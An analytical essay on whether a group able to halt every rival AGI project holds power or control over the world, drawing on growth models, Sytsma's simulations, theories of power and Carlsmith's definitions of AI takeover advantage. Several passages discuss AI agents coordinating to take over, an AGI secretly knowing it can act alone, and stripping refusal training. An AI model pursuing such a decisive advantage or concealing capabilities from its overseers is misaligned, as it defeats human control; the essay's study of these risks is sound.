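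A group that can halt AGI projects could bargain in the same way. A government that wanted an AGI for medical research would have to accept the group's conditions on how to run it, and perhaps on unrelated matters. But the government wouldn't give up more than the permission was worth to it. While AGI is only a promising technology, a government might trade some money or a seat on a committee for permission, but probably not a province. If whole economies came to depend on AGI, the group could ask for much more.

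### How a narrow power could widen

The ability to block AGI projects could turn from a narrow capability into a broad one as AGI transforms the economy. Pimpale argues that if an actor could permanently halt its rivals' attacks and technological development while continuing its own, its lead would grow until resistance was hopeless.

His premise assumes a stronger capability than blocking AGI projects. Someone who can halt all attacks has already neutralised every army, and someone who can halt all technological development has stopped much more than AGI. A group that can only block AGI projects leaves its rivals with their engineers, ordinary software and weapons programmes, so they will keep growing without AGI. For the argument to work in this narrower case, the group's economy would have to outgrow its rivals' by so much that its size alone gave the group control over them.

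Being able to halt rivals is also different from halting them. If the group leaves its machines switched off, the other projects will build AGIs and grow too, and its lead may shrink like any other. The growth argument therefore describes what the group could become by using the capability, but doesn't show that it controls the world now.

How long would it take? Let s be the holder's share of world output, g its yearly growth rate and h the growth rate of everyone else. At the start, the holder's output divided by everyone else's is s/(1−s). Each year that ratio rises by a factor of (1+g)/(1+h). The holder produces as much as the rest of the world combined when the ratio reaches 1, after t years:

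t = ln((1−s)/s) / ln((1+g)/(1+h))

A holder that starts with a 1% share of output and grows 30% a year, while everyone else grows 3%, reaches parity in ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.03) = 4.60 / 0.233, or about 20 years. If the holder's output doubles every year, it takes about 7 years. The table gives the years to parity for other starting points, again with 3% growth elsewhere.

| Holder's share at the start | 10% growth | 30% growth | 100% growth |
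|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 70 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| 25% | 17 years | 5 years | 2 years |

At 30% annual growth, a holder that starts with 1% of world output reaches parity with the rest of the world about 10 years sooner than one that starts with 0.1%. A holder that starts with 0.1% gets there about 20 years sooner if it grows at 100% instead of 30%. A state the size of the United States, with about a quarter of world output, reaches parity within five years at 30%. At 10%, roughly China's pace in its fastest decades, a company-sized holder would have to keep its rivals halted for about a century.

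Nobody knows whether AGI would bring growth of 30%, let alone 100%. A small economy growing that fast would also have to buy chips, metals and power equipment from the countries whose projects it was blocking.

### Why equal output is not yet control

A holder at parity makes as much as everyone else put together, but it can't make others obey until it turns that wealth into military or political power. Pimpale reports that some critics doubt this would happen as quickly as people assume, because developing a new weapon takes electricity, physical experiments and time, and armed forces then have to learn to use it. Other countries can also spend a larger share of their income on arms. If they spend 10% and the holder spends 5%, they outspend it two to one at parity.

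On the other hand, "everyone else" is nearly 200 countries that seldom act together, and the holder would overtake each of them long before it matched them all combined. Starting from 1% of world output and growing at 30% a year, it would pass a rival that began with 25% in about 14 years. It would also keep growing after reaching half of world output, and by the formula, going from half to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to half. After 40 years at 30%, a country outside the holder's territory might still set its own taxes, but the holder's economy would be 99 times the size of all the others combined.

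Nuclear weapons are the clearest reason why a country can have far greater economic output than another and still not control it. North Korea has a tiny economy, but far richer countries treat it with great caution. Pimpale lists the assumptions behind deterrence by retaliation: a country's leaders must be able and willing to strike back, enough of its weapons must survive the first attack, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage must have made at least one of these assumptions false.

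If the holder of a capability to halt AGI projects became very rich, it could build missile defences, shelters for its whole population, or sensors and weapons good enough to destroy every missile and submarine at once. But it could only test these defences fully in a war, so it couldn't be certain beforehand that they would work. Until it is confident enough to take that risk, a nuclear state with a hundredth of its income can refuse its orders on anything important. If the defences do work, the holder has a decisive strategic advantage, but that advantage comes from what it built with its wealth, not from the capability to halt AGI projects alone.

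### When leads compound and when they fade

The growth formula assumes that the holder grows faster, but history gives some reason to doubt that a technological lead would keep producing faster growth. A post summarising RAND's work on the subject, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that Britain once had a near-monopoly on machinery and America once dominated semiconductors, and that both lost their lead as others copied and caught up.

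In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would grow, citing two earlier writers who thought this could happen. Tom Davidson emphasised in a 2025 piece for the research group Forethought that differences in growth rates could give one country de facto strategic dominance through economic scale alone. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that decisive advantages could emerge even if AI progressed gradually.

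Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower. AI can do any work that people do, so income depends on how good each bloc's technology is, how widely it deploys AI and how much capital it has. A decisive economic advantage is a situation in which the leader's gains feed on themselves so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in any useful time. The model tracks the gaps between the two blocs, measured as logarithms:

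- technology gap: dx/dt = φ + a·x + β·z
- deployment gap: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + b·z − (a penalty when deployment outruns hardware)
- hardware gap: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + c·h

Here y is the gap in income per person. The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. The coefficient a is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. If a is −0.14, copying alone would halve the technology gap in about five years. The equivalent coefficients for deployment and hardware are b and c. β measures how much the leader learns by running AI at scale, ρ how much deployment speeds up as technology improves, and μ how much of any extra income goes into chips and data centres. When deployment exceeds what the hardware can support, the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

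When hardware is plentiful and investment moves fast, a lead fades if and only if a + b is negative and a·b is larger than β·ρ. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, a and b are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so a·b is 0.0625, β·ρ is 0.005, and the lead fades. In the "development flywheel" example, a and b are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9, so a·b is 0.04, β·ρ is 0.81, and the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly.

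Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times, each time over 20 simulated years, drawing the coefficients at random from wide ranges. The runs differed in the length of the head start and in whether investment responded quickly or slowly. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome, with fast investment before the slash and slow investment after it.

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays under 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
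|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 / 23.6 | 33.8 / 37.6 | 45.8 / 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 / 22.2 | 27.0 / 33.0 | 52.8 / 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 / 20.0 | 22.8 / 34.4 | 56.6 / 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 / 20.2 | 16.4 / 21.4 | 62.0 / 58.4 |

A longer head start barely changes how often the lead fades, but it makes a huge lead more common. In the middle group the lead technically grows, but after 20 years the leader's income is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

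These figures should not be read as probabilities, because they depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for a, which is positive when AI progress feeds on itself. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had a positive value. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, against only about 5% of the others, so runs with a positive value made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached it. The top of the range, 0.50, comes from an estimate of how much AI could speed up its own software research, combined with assumptions that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Someone who thinks rivals usually catch up by copying would draw from a different range and get far fewer runaway leads.

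The follower in the model keeps building AI and copying the leader throughout, unlike a rival whose projects the holder has shut down. But the equations suggest that if a is negative only because the follower copies, a halt would move it to zero. Then a·b would also be zero, which is less than β·ρ if learning and deployment reinforce each other at all, so a lead that would fade under competition would grow under a halt.

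A technology lead may not grow fast. With b at −0.2, β and ρ at 0.1 and plenty of hardware, a two-fold lead takes about 17 years to become four-fold. With β and ρ at 0.5, it takes less than two years. Sytsma considers both coefficients speculative and gives each a range from 0 to 1 because no historical evidence establishes their values.

The result supports Pimpale's point that stopping rivals removes the force that has eroded most technological leads, but it is weaker support for his conclusion. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can compel anyone, and leaves open whether it would turn into political or military dominance. The model omits third countries, alliances, explicit trade and AI accidents. Its equations are linear, so a growing gap grows without limit. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite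 size.

Still, a 100-fold gap in income per person would put the follower in a difficult position. Sytsma calculates that a leader putting a tenth of its income into hardware would then spend ten times the follower's entire output on it every year. This assumes that the two blocs have similar populations. Income per person is a less useful measure for a small holder. A territory with 1% of the world's people and 100 times everyone else's income per person would produce just over half of world output, which only matches the parity in the earlier calculation.

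### What could keep the gap from opening

The holder might stop its own development too, since a team that wants to halt AGI because it thinks AGI is dangerous has reason to be wary of its own next system. If it neither develops AGI further nor uses it in the economy, it grows at the same rate as everyone else. The denominator in the formula is then ln 1, which is zero, so the holder never reaches parity and its capability stays as narrow as it was at the start.

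A holder could restrain itself less completely by stopping development but still using the AGI it has. Suppose this makes its economy ten times larger, after which it grows at the same rate as the rest of the world's. A holder that began with 1% of world output would end up with about 9%, which is a lot for one company but not control of the world. That estimate may be too low, because AI workers, unlike people, can multiply as fast as someone builds hardware for them. A holder that reinvested its output could keep growing for a long time without better software. To keep the capability narrow, it would have to limit how widely it used AGI as well as how far it developed it.

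Technology also spreads. While the halt lasts, rivals can't copy the holder's AGI, but they can copy its inventions. A new battery or drug works just as well in a country without AGI, and the holder gets rich partly by selling them abroad. If this raised growth in the rest of the world from 3% to 10%, a holder with a 1% share growing at 30% would need about 27 years to reach parity instead of 20. If growth elsewhere rose to 20%, it would need about 57 years. The holder could keep its best inventions at home, but then it would lose the sales.

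Secrets also leak. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls on chips. According to the RAND summary, a country can close the gap in models while still lagging in data centres and in how widely it uses AI. That is a fair point about ordinary competition, but it is less reassuring for a halt to AGI projects, because a leaked model that runs on modest hardware gives the holder another project to find and stop.

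Other countries' control of supply chains may be the strongest of these constraints, at least early on. Sytsma tested something similar by letting the follower act against the leader once the leader's income was five times the follower's. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its data centre construction. The other, "ecosystem containment", kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the percentage of 100-fold leads that weak, medium and strong versions of each policy prevented within the 20 years.

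| Policy | AI progress feeds on itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3.0 / 6.2 / 11.5 | 30.1 / 67.5 / 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 9.6 / 14.5 / 19.3 |

Where AI progress sped up further progress, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold leads if it began early, and that share fell quickly with delay.

The rest of the world should do better against a small holder than Sytsma's follower does, because it begins with nearly all of the mines, factories and power stations. If the holder starts with 1% of world output and grows 30% a year, it has only about 9% after ten years, and it would buy much of what it needs from countries that could refuse to sell. If it grows 100% a year, it has almost 90% by then, so a boycott would come too late.

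## Whether power that is never used is still power

The holder in those calculations gets rich by halting its rivals. Anyone who thinks it controls the world even with its machines switched off must count latent power (what an actor could bring about if it chose) as equal to exercised power (what an actor brings about by acting or threatening to act).

### Whether the will to act belongs in the definition

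Writers on decisive strategic advantage disagree about whether the holder must be willing to use it. Bostrom thinks an unwilling holder can still have the advantage. In *Superintelligence* he lists reasons why a holder might not use it, including the cost of a takeover, and that list only makes sense if a reluctant holder still has the advantage.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2024 about AI systems that might turn on people, defined a system as having the advantage if it would succeed in taking over the world if it tried. From that point, people rely on the system's motives instead of its weakness. Carlsmith adds that there may be no exact moment when this happens, since any attempt succeeds only with some probability and each new system may have a better chance than the last.

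Pimpale argues that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly gives the owner a decisive advantage. Many actors dislike risk, or have moral or political limits on what they will do. His example is a disease that would kill 99% of people and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to release it, but a democratic country would not, so the disease would give only the terrorists a decisive advantage.

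Counting willingness to use a weapon as part of the advantage suits Pimpale's purpose of working out which weapons are worth worrying about. It works less well for deciding who has power, because willingness can change overnight while the weapons stay the same. Suppose a laboratory's cautious chief executive retires and a reckless one takes over. On this definition, the laboratory gains the advantage that day. It seems more natural to say that the laboratory had the advantage all along and that a more dangerous person now controls it. Pimpale requires only "plausible" will, so he could reply that a reckless successor was always plausible, but then very few holders of such weapons would fail his test.

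Carlsmith's definition also has a gap familiar to philosophers who study abilities. The traditional analysis is that someone can do a thing if they would do it when they tried, but some people can't try. A man terrified of snakes would succeed in picking one up if he tried, yet he may be unable to make himself try. Likewise, a laboratory may be unable to launch an attack that would succeed, because its rules require a unanimous board vote and two members are committed pacifists.

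The three tests were written for world domination, but they carry over to halting rival projects:

| Holder of the means to halt every rival | Ability alone (Bostrom) | Success if it tried (Carlsmith) | Ability and plausible will (Pimpale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to halt them this year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would halt them only to prevent a disaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would not halt them whatever happened | Yes | Yes | No |
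| Has rules that make an attempt impossible | Doubtful | Yes | No |

People who want a safe AGI in order to prevent someone else's lethal one mostly belong in the second row, where the definitions agree. So, at least for them, the dispute about will matters less than it first seems.

### Effects on behaviour

Political scientists had a similar argument about power in general. It began with *The Concept of Power* (1957), in which Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, since they would have driven on the right anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them. Dahl concludes that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

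He then turns this into a number. Let w be something A might do and x a response by B. The amount of A's power is

M = P(x, if A does w) − P(x, if A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M, the amount of power the professor has over Jones, is 0.98.

Suppose a rival AGI project has a 5% chance of closing this year if the holder leaves its machines off and a 95% chance if the holder switches them on. Then M, the difference between these probabilities, is 0.90 even if the holder never switches them on. On this reading, Dahl's formula already allows for unused power.

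Dahl's conditions make it harder to count an unused capability as power. He separates the base of someone's power, the resources they could exploit, from the means of exploiting it, such as threats and promises. The base is "inert, passive" until somebody exploits it. There must also be a connection between the two parties, and one party's attempt to influence the other must come before the other's response. A group that keeps its machines secret, threatens nobody and does nothing has a base but no means.

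Power that has never been used is also hard to measure. Dahl and two colleagues used records of Senate votes from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 American senators by influence. A holder that has never acted has no such record, so the 0.90 has to come from tests or guesswork.

Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objects that Dahl's conditions leave out influence through anticipated reactions, where B changes course because of what A might do. He also contrasts Dahl's definition of power with that of the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, which doesn't require any effect on behaviour. The choice between them matters only if the capability changes nobody's behaviour, for instance because it is secret.

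Dahl's formula also omits the cost of the act. One holder might be able to halt its rivals by cancelling contracts at data centres it owns, while another might have to destroy chips that its own country's hospitals and banks depend on. If both would succeed 95% of the time, they have the same M. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, Harsanyi (1962) argues that a proper measure must include what it costs A to acquire or use the power and what it costs B not to comply.

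I think most readers would agree that Harsanyi's approach addresses Pimpale's worry better than a rule that someone unwilling to use their power has no advantage.

The more reluctant someone is to use a capability, the less power it gives them, and strong enough reluctance can rule out its use. The democracy with the plague is so reluctant to release it that the plague gives the country almost no power, but the country would have more power if it found a way to use the disease on a small scale.

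The cost to B depends on what B expects. For example, a rival might have a project worth $5 billion if it survives, and stand to lose $15 billion of equipment in an attack. If the chance that the holder attacks is q, carrying on is worth 5(1 − q) − 15q = 5 − 20q billion dollars, so the rival should carry on if q is below 25% and close the project if it is above. Two holders with identical machines, one with a 10% chance of using them and the other with a 40% chance, would therefore have very different power over this rival, provided it knew the odds.

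### Power as an ability

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss rejects the idea of finding power in its effects. Following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, he calls it a fallacy to identify a power with its exercise. Whisky, for example, has the power to make people drunk while it is still in the bottle. Morriss thinks it is also a mistake to identify a power with its vehicle, the thing that gives rise to it, which for whisky is the alcohol.

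Most philosophers would side with Morriss on the first point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes abilities as a kind of power. The second point is more open to dispute. Dowding, a political scientist, argues that measuring power by resources is not a fallacy if they are compared with other people's resources. By that measure, a machine that destroys rivals' chips gives its owner a great deal of power when nobody can defend against it, and much less once others can shoot it down.

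Morriss also separates ability from what he calls ableness, which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. A good swimmer in the middle of a desert has the ability to swim but isn't able to swim there. Similarly, a laboratory whose AGI could design chip-destroying machines, given two years and a factory, has an ability, but it can't stop anyone this week. In two years its rivals may have caught up, or a government may have seized the laboratory.

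A group that can halt its rivals already has power, but it doesn't follow that it has control. A driver asleep at the wheel has the power to steer, since his hands and the steering work, but he isn't controlling the car.

Morriss asks why anybody needs a concept of power, a question Hayward and Lukes (2012), in *Nobody to Shoot*, call excellent and neglected. The answer depends on what the concept is used for. A government deciding whether to defend itself against a laboratory needs to know what the laboratory could do. Someone deciding whom to blame for a disaster also needs to know what the laboratory knew and what it would have had to sacrifice to act.

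### The kind master

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, cares about unused power for moral reasons. He imagines a slave whose master never interferes with him, but only because the master happens to be good-natured. The master could start interfering at any time. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree, because the master dominates him by having an unchecked capacity to interfere in his choices.

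By this standard, a group with the capability to halt every AGI project dominates everyone who wants to build an AGI, even if the group is friendly. This is true only if the group's power is unchecked. If a court or a treaty body could reliably stop the group from acting on a whim, the projects would no longer depend on its goodwill. The domination covers only the choice to build an AGI, unless the group's means of halting projects can hurt people in other ways.

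Domination isn't quite control either, since a master who ignores his slave doesn't direct what the slave does. Another of Pettit's examples comes closer, in which a cowboy rides alongside a herd that is already going the right way. He does nothing, but he would drive back any animal that strayed. He controls where the herd goes, even on a day when no animal strays.

What separates the cowboy from the sleeping driver is that he has a line and would act if the herd crossed it. Suppose that, left alone, there is a 30% chance that some rival will start to build an AGI that nobody can control, and that the holder's machines would stop it in nine attempts out of ten. The chance of a disaster then depends on how likely the holder is to step in:

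| Chance that the holder would step in | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 16.5% |
| 0% | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a holder can control an outcome without acting. The holder in the top row cuts the danger by nine-tenths, although in seven cases out of ten it never has to act. The holder in the bottom row has the same machines and changes nothing, although on Pettit's view it still dominates its rivals. So the holder's will, in the form of a standing readiness to act under some conditions, belongs in an account of control but not in an account of power or domination.

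Critics of Pettit think he worries too much about mere possibilities. They argue that even under the rule of law, a rogue police officer or a mugger could attack anyone at any time, so if the mere capacity to interfere made people unfree, nobody would ever be free. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* describes the view these critics prefer, that people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. On this view, a holder with a 1% chance a year of using its capability would take away very little freedom in any one year.

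If a capability has a 1% chance of being used each year, the chance that it is used at least once in fifty years is about 39%. The annual chance is unlikely to stay at 1% for that long, because leaders change and a small group can change its mind quickly. Someone who cares only about how likely the capability is to be used still has good reason to worry if a few people hold it permanently.

### Groups that could act together

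In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) raises a different objection to Pettit, which bears more directly on who holds the capability. Simpson argues that the people must have the power to resist their government to be free from its domination. But a people strong enough to do that is also strong enough to overpower any one citizen. Each citizen therefore lives under the domination of either the government or the people, which makes the freedom Pettit wants impossible. The argument also applies to small groups, because any few neighbours could gang up on someone.

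Lovett and Pettit's reply, *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2018), disputes the picture of the people as a team. Citizens can keep a government in check through elections, lawsuits and protests without ever forming a single body with a single plan. Nobody can decide what an unformed group will do, so the group can't interfere with anyone at will. This argument is good for whole nations but weaker for three muggers, who can form a team in five minutes. How easily a group could organise seems to matter more than whether it has done so yet.

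Carlsmith builds something like this into his account of advantage. He distinguishes four kinds:

- With a **unilateral** advantage, one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- With a **coordination** advantage, a set of agents could take over together, and working together is a real option for them.
- With a **short-term correlation** advantage, people would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
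- With a **long-term correlation** advantage, the same would happen even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

He points out that agents set to watch one another may have no private channel for conspiring, in which case they lack the coordination advantage however strong they are together. He also notes that no one today could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but that some groups of people, perhaps including some within individual countries, may already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage. He asks how much of our comfort with this comes from trusting their motives and how much from other things.

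The same is true of halting AGI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. If its engineers all stopped work, the supply of better AI chips would shrink within a few years, though projects could keep using the chips they had. If engineers at ASML and the big chip factories all resigned separately because the same accident frightened them, their resignations would be correlated. Hardly anybody thinks of these engineers as rulers of AI, surely because they have no common plan and would find it very hard to agree on one.

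Some large set of people has therefore always been able to halt AGI projects by acting together. When one group gains the capability to halt them, the set becomes small enough to reach a decision easily. Pimpale describes an intermediate case, a treaty that creates a joint international AI project and strongly punishes countries that break away. In his view, this would give the project's collective leadership a decisive advantage. The countries could have acted together before the treaty, but the treaty creates a leadership that can make the decision.

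### Whether a laboratory is one actor

Carlsmith counts several copies of an AI as one agent if they work towards the same goals in the world and share a common origin, such as the same trained model. A laboratory's staff would not count as one agent by this test, because they have different aims and could refuse an order.

If an attack needs ten people to cooperate, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, all ten obey only 35% of the time. That estimate is crude, because a determined boss would replace anyone who refused, and people tend to obey or rebel together. Large groups do sometimes refuse, though. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Although the board had the legal authority to remove him, the employees together had enough power to make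 the removal fail.

A capability that depends on such a staff is a coordination advantage, even if one person formally heads the organisation. Whether the chief executive also has the capability depends on how many of the staff she needs, and AGI could make that number very small. If the system plans and carries out the attack, two people with the right passwords may be enough, and if each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, both will obey 81% of the time. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee with a few hours' control of an AGI, or a military coup that held it for a few days, could gain a decisive advantage. If so, the advantage belongs to whoever controls the AGI at the time, and the laboratory as a whole may have less control over it than outsiders assume.

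The AGI might also refuse. If its makers have trained it to reject orders to attack other projects, and the training holds, nobody at the laboratory can use it to stop a rival project. But if an engineer could remove that training in a week, the laboratory has the capability with a week's delay, which is probably too short for its rivals to do much.

### A monopoly that excludes nobody

American competition law offers a precedent for treating unused power as power. In *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of three companies that together made more than two-thirds of the country's cigarettes. The trial judge had not required proof that the companies drove competitors out, and the justices assumed that they had not done so. The important question for the Court was whether the companies had the power to raise prices or exclude competition "when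 it is desired to do so".

This ruling clearly supports the view that unused power is still power. A laboratory able to stop every other AGI project has the power to exclude its competitors, whether or not it ever does. But to be guilty, the companies also had to have conspired to gain or keep the power, and to have had "the intent and purpose to exercise" it.

In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) the US Supreme Court held that unlawful monopolisation requires both monopoly power and the wilful acquisition or maintenance of it, rather than growth through a better product, business skill or historical accident. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it stated that merely possessing monopoly power is not unlawful. Likewise, someone can judge that a laboratory has power over its rivals without accusing it of wrongdoing.

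Monopoly power is narrower in scope than world control. Courts define the market before they ask whether a company has monopoly power, and a company with power over cigarettes doesn't thereby have power over shoes. By analogy, the capability to halt AGI projects is power only over who builds AGI, at least until whole economies depend on AGI. A cigarette company also has to obey the court that convicts it, and it is far from certain that a group with such a capability would have to.

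### Permission by doing nothing

Some people would argue, without relying on any theory of latent power, that unused power is still power. If a group could stop every AGI project and doesn't, they would say, it has in effect permitted every project that continues. Doing nothing is therefore one of the group's decisions, and since deciding which projects continue means deciding the future of AI, the group is already in charge.

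"Permit" can mean two things. A strong man on a bus who could silence any passenger in one sense permits them all to talk, but their talking doesn't depend on any decision of his. A prison guard who lets the prisoners talk has a rule in mind and would stop them if they broke it, so their conversation depends on what the guard will tolerate. A laboratory that reviews each rival project every month, and would halt any that crossed a line, permits those projects as the guard does, while a laboratory that has never thought about the matter permits them only as the man on the bus does.

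Whether the holder has permitted a project also depends on how dangerous it would be to stop it. If stopping a foreign project meant risking a nuclear war, it would be strange to say that the holder had permitted it by doing nothing, just as a customer who could have thrown herself at an armed robber didn't permit the robbery. Permitting something isn't the same as controlling it either, since several actors may each have been able to stop it. Any permanent member of the Security Council can block a resolution, so all five permit each one that passes, but none of them controls the council. An AGI project likewise needs its own government to leave it alone. The holder's position is special because it can stop all the projects, including those that every government would like to protect.

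Even if the holder of a capability is happy with an outcome, it may have done nothing to bring it about. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the claim that people who get what they want without trying are lucky, and that luck is not power. Dahl ran into a related problem when he ranked senators by influence. A senator who always guessed which way the majority would go, and voted with it, would rank among the most influential. A laboratory that approves of whatever its rivals do could look powerful in the same misleading way.

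So the argument from omission works if the holder of the capability knows what it can do, would accept the consequences of doing it, and has some idea of what it won't tolerate. Such a holder controls whether other AGI projects exist, even if it never stops one. The argument doesn't show that the holder controls anything else, because letting a project continue doesn't mean choosing the project's purpose or what the rest of the country does.

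Blame is a separate question. Hayward and Lukes distinguish moral responsibility, which implies fault, from political responsibility for outcomes that many people contribute to, whether or not any of them is at fault. If a rival's AGI caused a catastrophe that several governments and a laboratory could each have prevented, it might be right to hold all of them politically responsible, but it wouldn't follow that any of them had been in control.

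### A holder that does not know

A person is locked in a room with a keypad by the door that opens with a six-digit code. She is physically able to type the code but doesn't know it, so she can leave in one sense but not in another.

A laboratory could have such power without knowing it if its AGI were able to find a flaw common to every AI chip and nobody had asked it to look. Developers often learn what a model can do only when somebody gives it the right test. The models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network presumably had the necessary skill before AISI tested them, and the same may be true of more dangerous skills. The laboratory might meet Carlsmith's definition, since an attempt would succeed. But it hasn't chosen to let its rivals continue, it has no limit that it would enforce, and neither its staff nor anyone else acts differently because of the capability. At most, it has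 power that it could discover, and having that power does not give it control of anything.

A team is more likely to have partial knowledge of its system's capability than none. It might estimate a 60% chance that the system could halt every rival and have no safe way to learn more. If the true chance were 99%, the team would have far more power than it was prepared to use, and its own estimate would limit its control in practice. The team could also believe it had a capability that it lacked.

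The AGI might also know that it can perform a pivotal act when people don't. If it had worked out how to stop every other project and told no one, it alone could decide whether to do so, and the laboratory that owns it would not hold that power. Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when an AI first gains a decisive advantage.

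## How others respond to a capability that has not been used

Once other people learn or suspect that a group can halt every rival AGI project, or soon will be able to, they may give way before anyone asks them to, or they may attack while an attack can still succeed. The argument from reactions, which treats the capability as control because others will defer to it, depends on them giving way.

### Giving way without a threat

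People sometimes change course because of what a powerful person might do. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and Nagel thought Dahl's conditions left it out. A junior minister who drops a proposal because the prime minister would hate it has given way, although the two never discussed it. This kind of influence is hard to detect because the proposal is never made.

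An AGI company could defer to a holder in the same way, by keeping its systems small or staying out of military work. It would have to believe that the holder can and might stop it, and guess what the holder won't tolerate.

Take the earlier example of a project worth $5 billion with $15 billion of equipment at risk, and suppose the company can also build it smaller, with both figures shrinking in proportion. The holder will destroy any project above a certain size. If the company knows that the limit is 60% of full size, it builds up to 60% and makes $3 billion. If it has no idea where the limit is and thinks every size equally likely, a project of size s survives with a chance of 1 − s. Its expected value in billions is then

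5s(1 − s) − 15s² = 5s − 20s²

which is highest when s is one eighth. A holder that says nothing therefore gets much more restraint out of this company than one that publishes its limit.

That restraint may not be what the holder wants. For example, the company might abandon a safe medical project that the holder would have welcomed. Similarly, if a herd huddles in a corner because it has misjudged what Pettit's cowboy wants, it isn't going where he chose. So a silent holder can have a large effect on its rivals without controlling them well.

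The holder also anticipates how others would react. A laboratory that could halt foreign projects may hold back because of what it expects its own government would do if it tried.

### Capabilities that work only in secret

Pimpale separates public capabilities, which a holder can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which others could neutralise if they knew about them. American nuclear weapons are public, while a drone swarm that an AI laboratory has secretly built is covert because it is valuable only while the state doesn't know of it. Pimpale expects covert capabilities to do more harm, since the holder gets nothing from them without using them.

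Others can defer to a capability only if they know about it, so the argument from reactions applies mainly to public capabilities. Machines that are already in every country, destroy AI chips on command and resist removal would be a public capability, and their owner could announce them without losing the capability. A flaw common to all AI chips would have to stay secret, because rivals would patch it or disconnect their computers if the holder described it.

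In an intermediate case, a holder with ten such flaws could reveal one to prove its skill and say that it has others. It would lose a tenth of its arsenal, and its rivals would have to guess whether the rest existed. How much they conceded would depend on how likely they thought that was.

Pimpale thinks that usually only states can hold public capabilities. A government that learns of a dangerous weapon inside a company can send in the police, but nobody can do that to a nuclear power. A laboratory acting alone is therefore likely to have a covert capability, to which nobody defers.

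States face the same difficulty. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes how Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made concessions. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

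A capability that needs surprise also gives everyone a reason to strike first. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for this. Let f be the share of the disputed benefits that war destroys. Let g be the gap between a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if the other side does. When both sides care enough about the future, no peaceful division is safe if

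g × (1 − f) > f

If war destroys 20% of the benefits, a gap of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A covert capability that wins if used by surprise and fails if discovered would create a much larger gap.

Fearon doubts that this logic causes many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

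### Fear before the capability exists

Critch argued in 2022 that merely intending to shut down rivals does damage years before anyone can act on the intention. People change jobs, so other laboratories will hear of the plan. They will conclude that the team is willing to break into their property, and their staff may fear for their physical safety if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. Each laboratory will also want to reach AGI first, to keep some control over the future and to apply its own theory of how to make AGI safe, and this fear and competition will lead them all to take more risks.

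He thinks humanity should develop the hardware-destroying tools for emergencies, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet, but that AGI laboratories shouldn't be the ones planning to build them. A laboratory could instead show alarming new abilities to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

One critic of Critch accepts that intending to perform a pivotal act would cause trouble, but says Critch never makes the comparison that matters, between aiming for a unilateral act and aiming for an agreement among governments. The critic believes that aiming for the unilateral act is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for other people's reactions.

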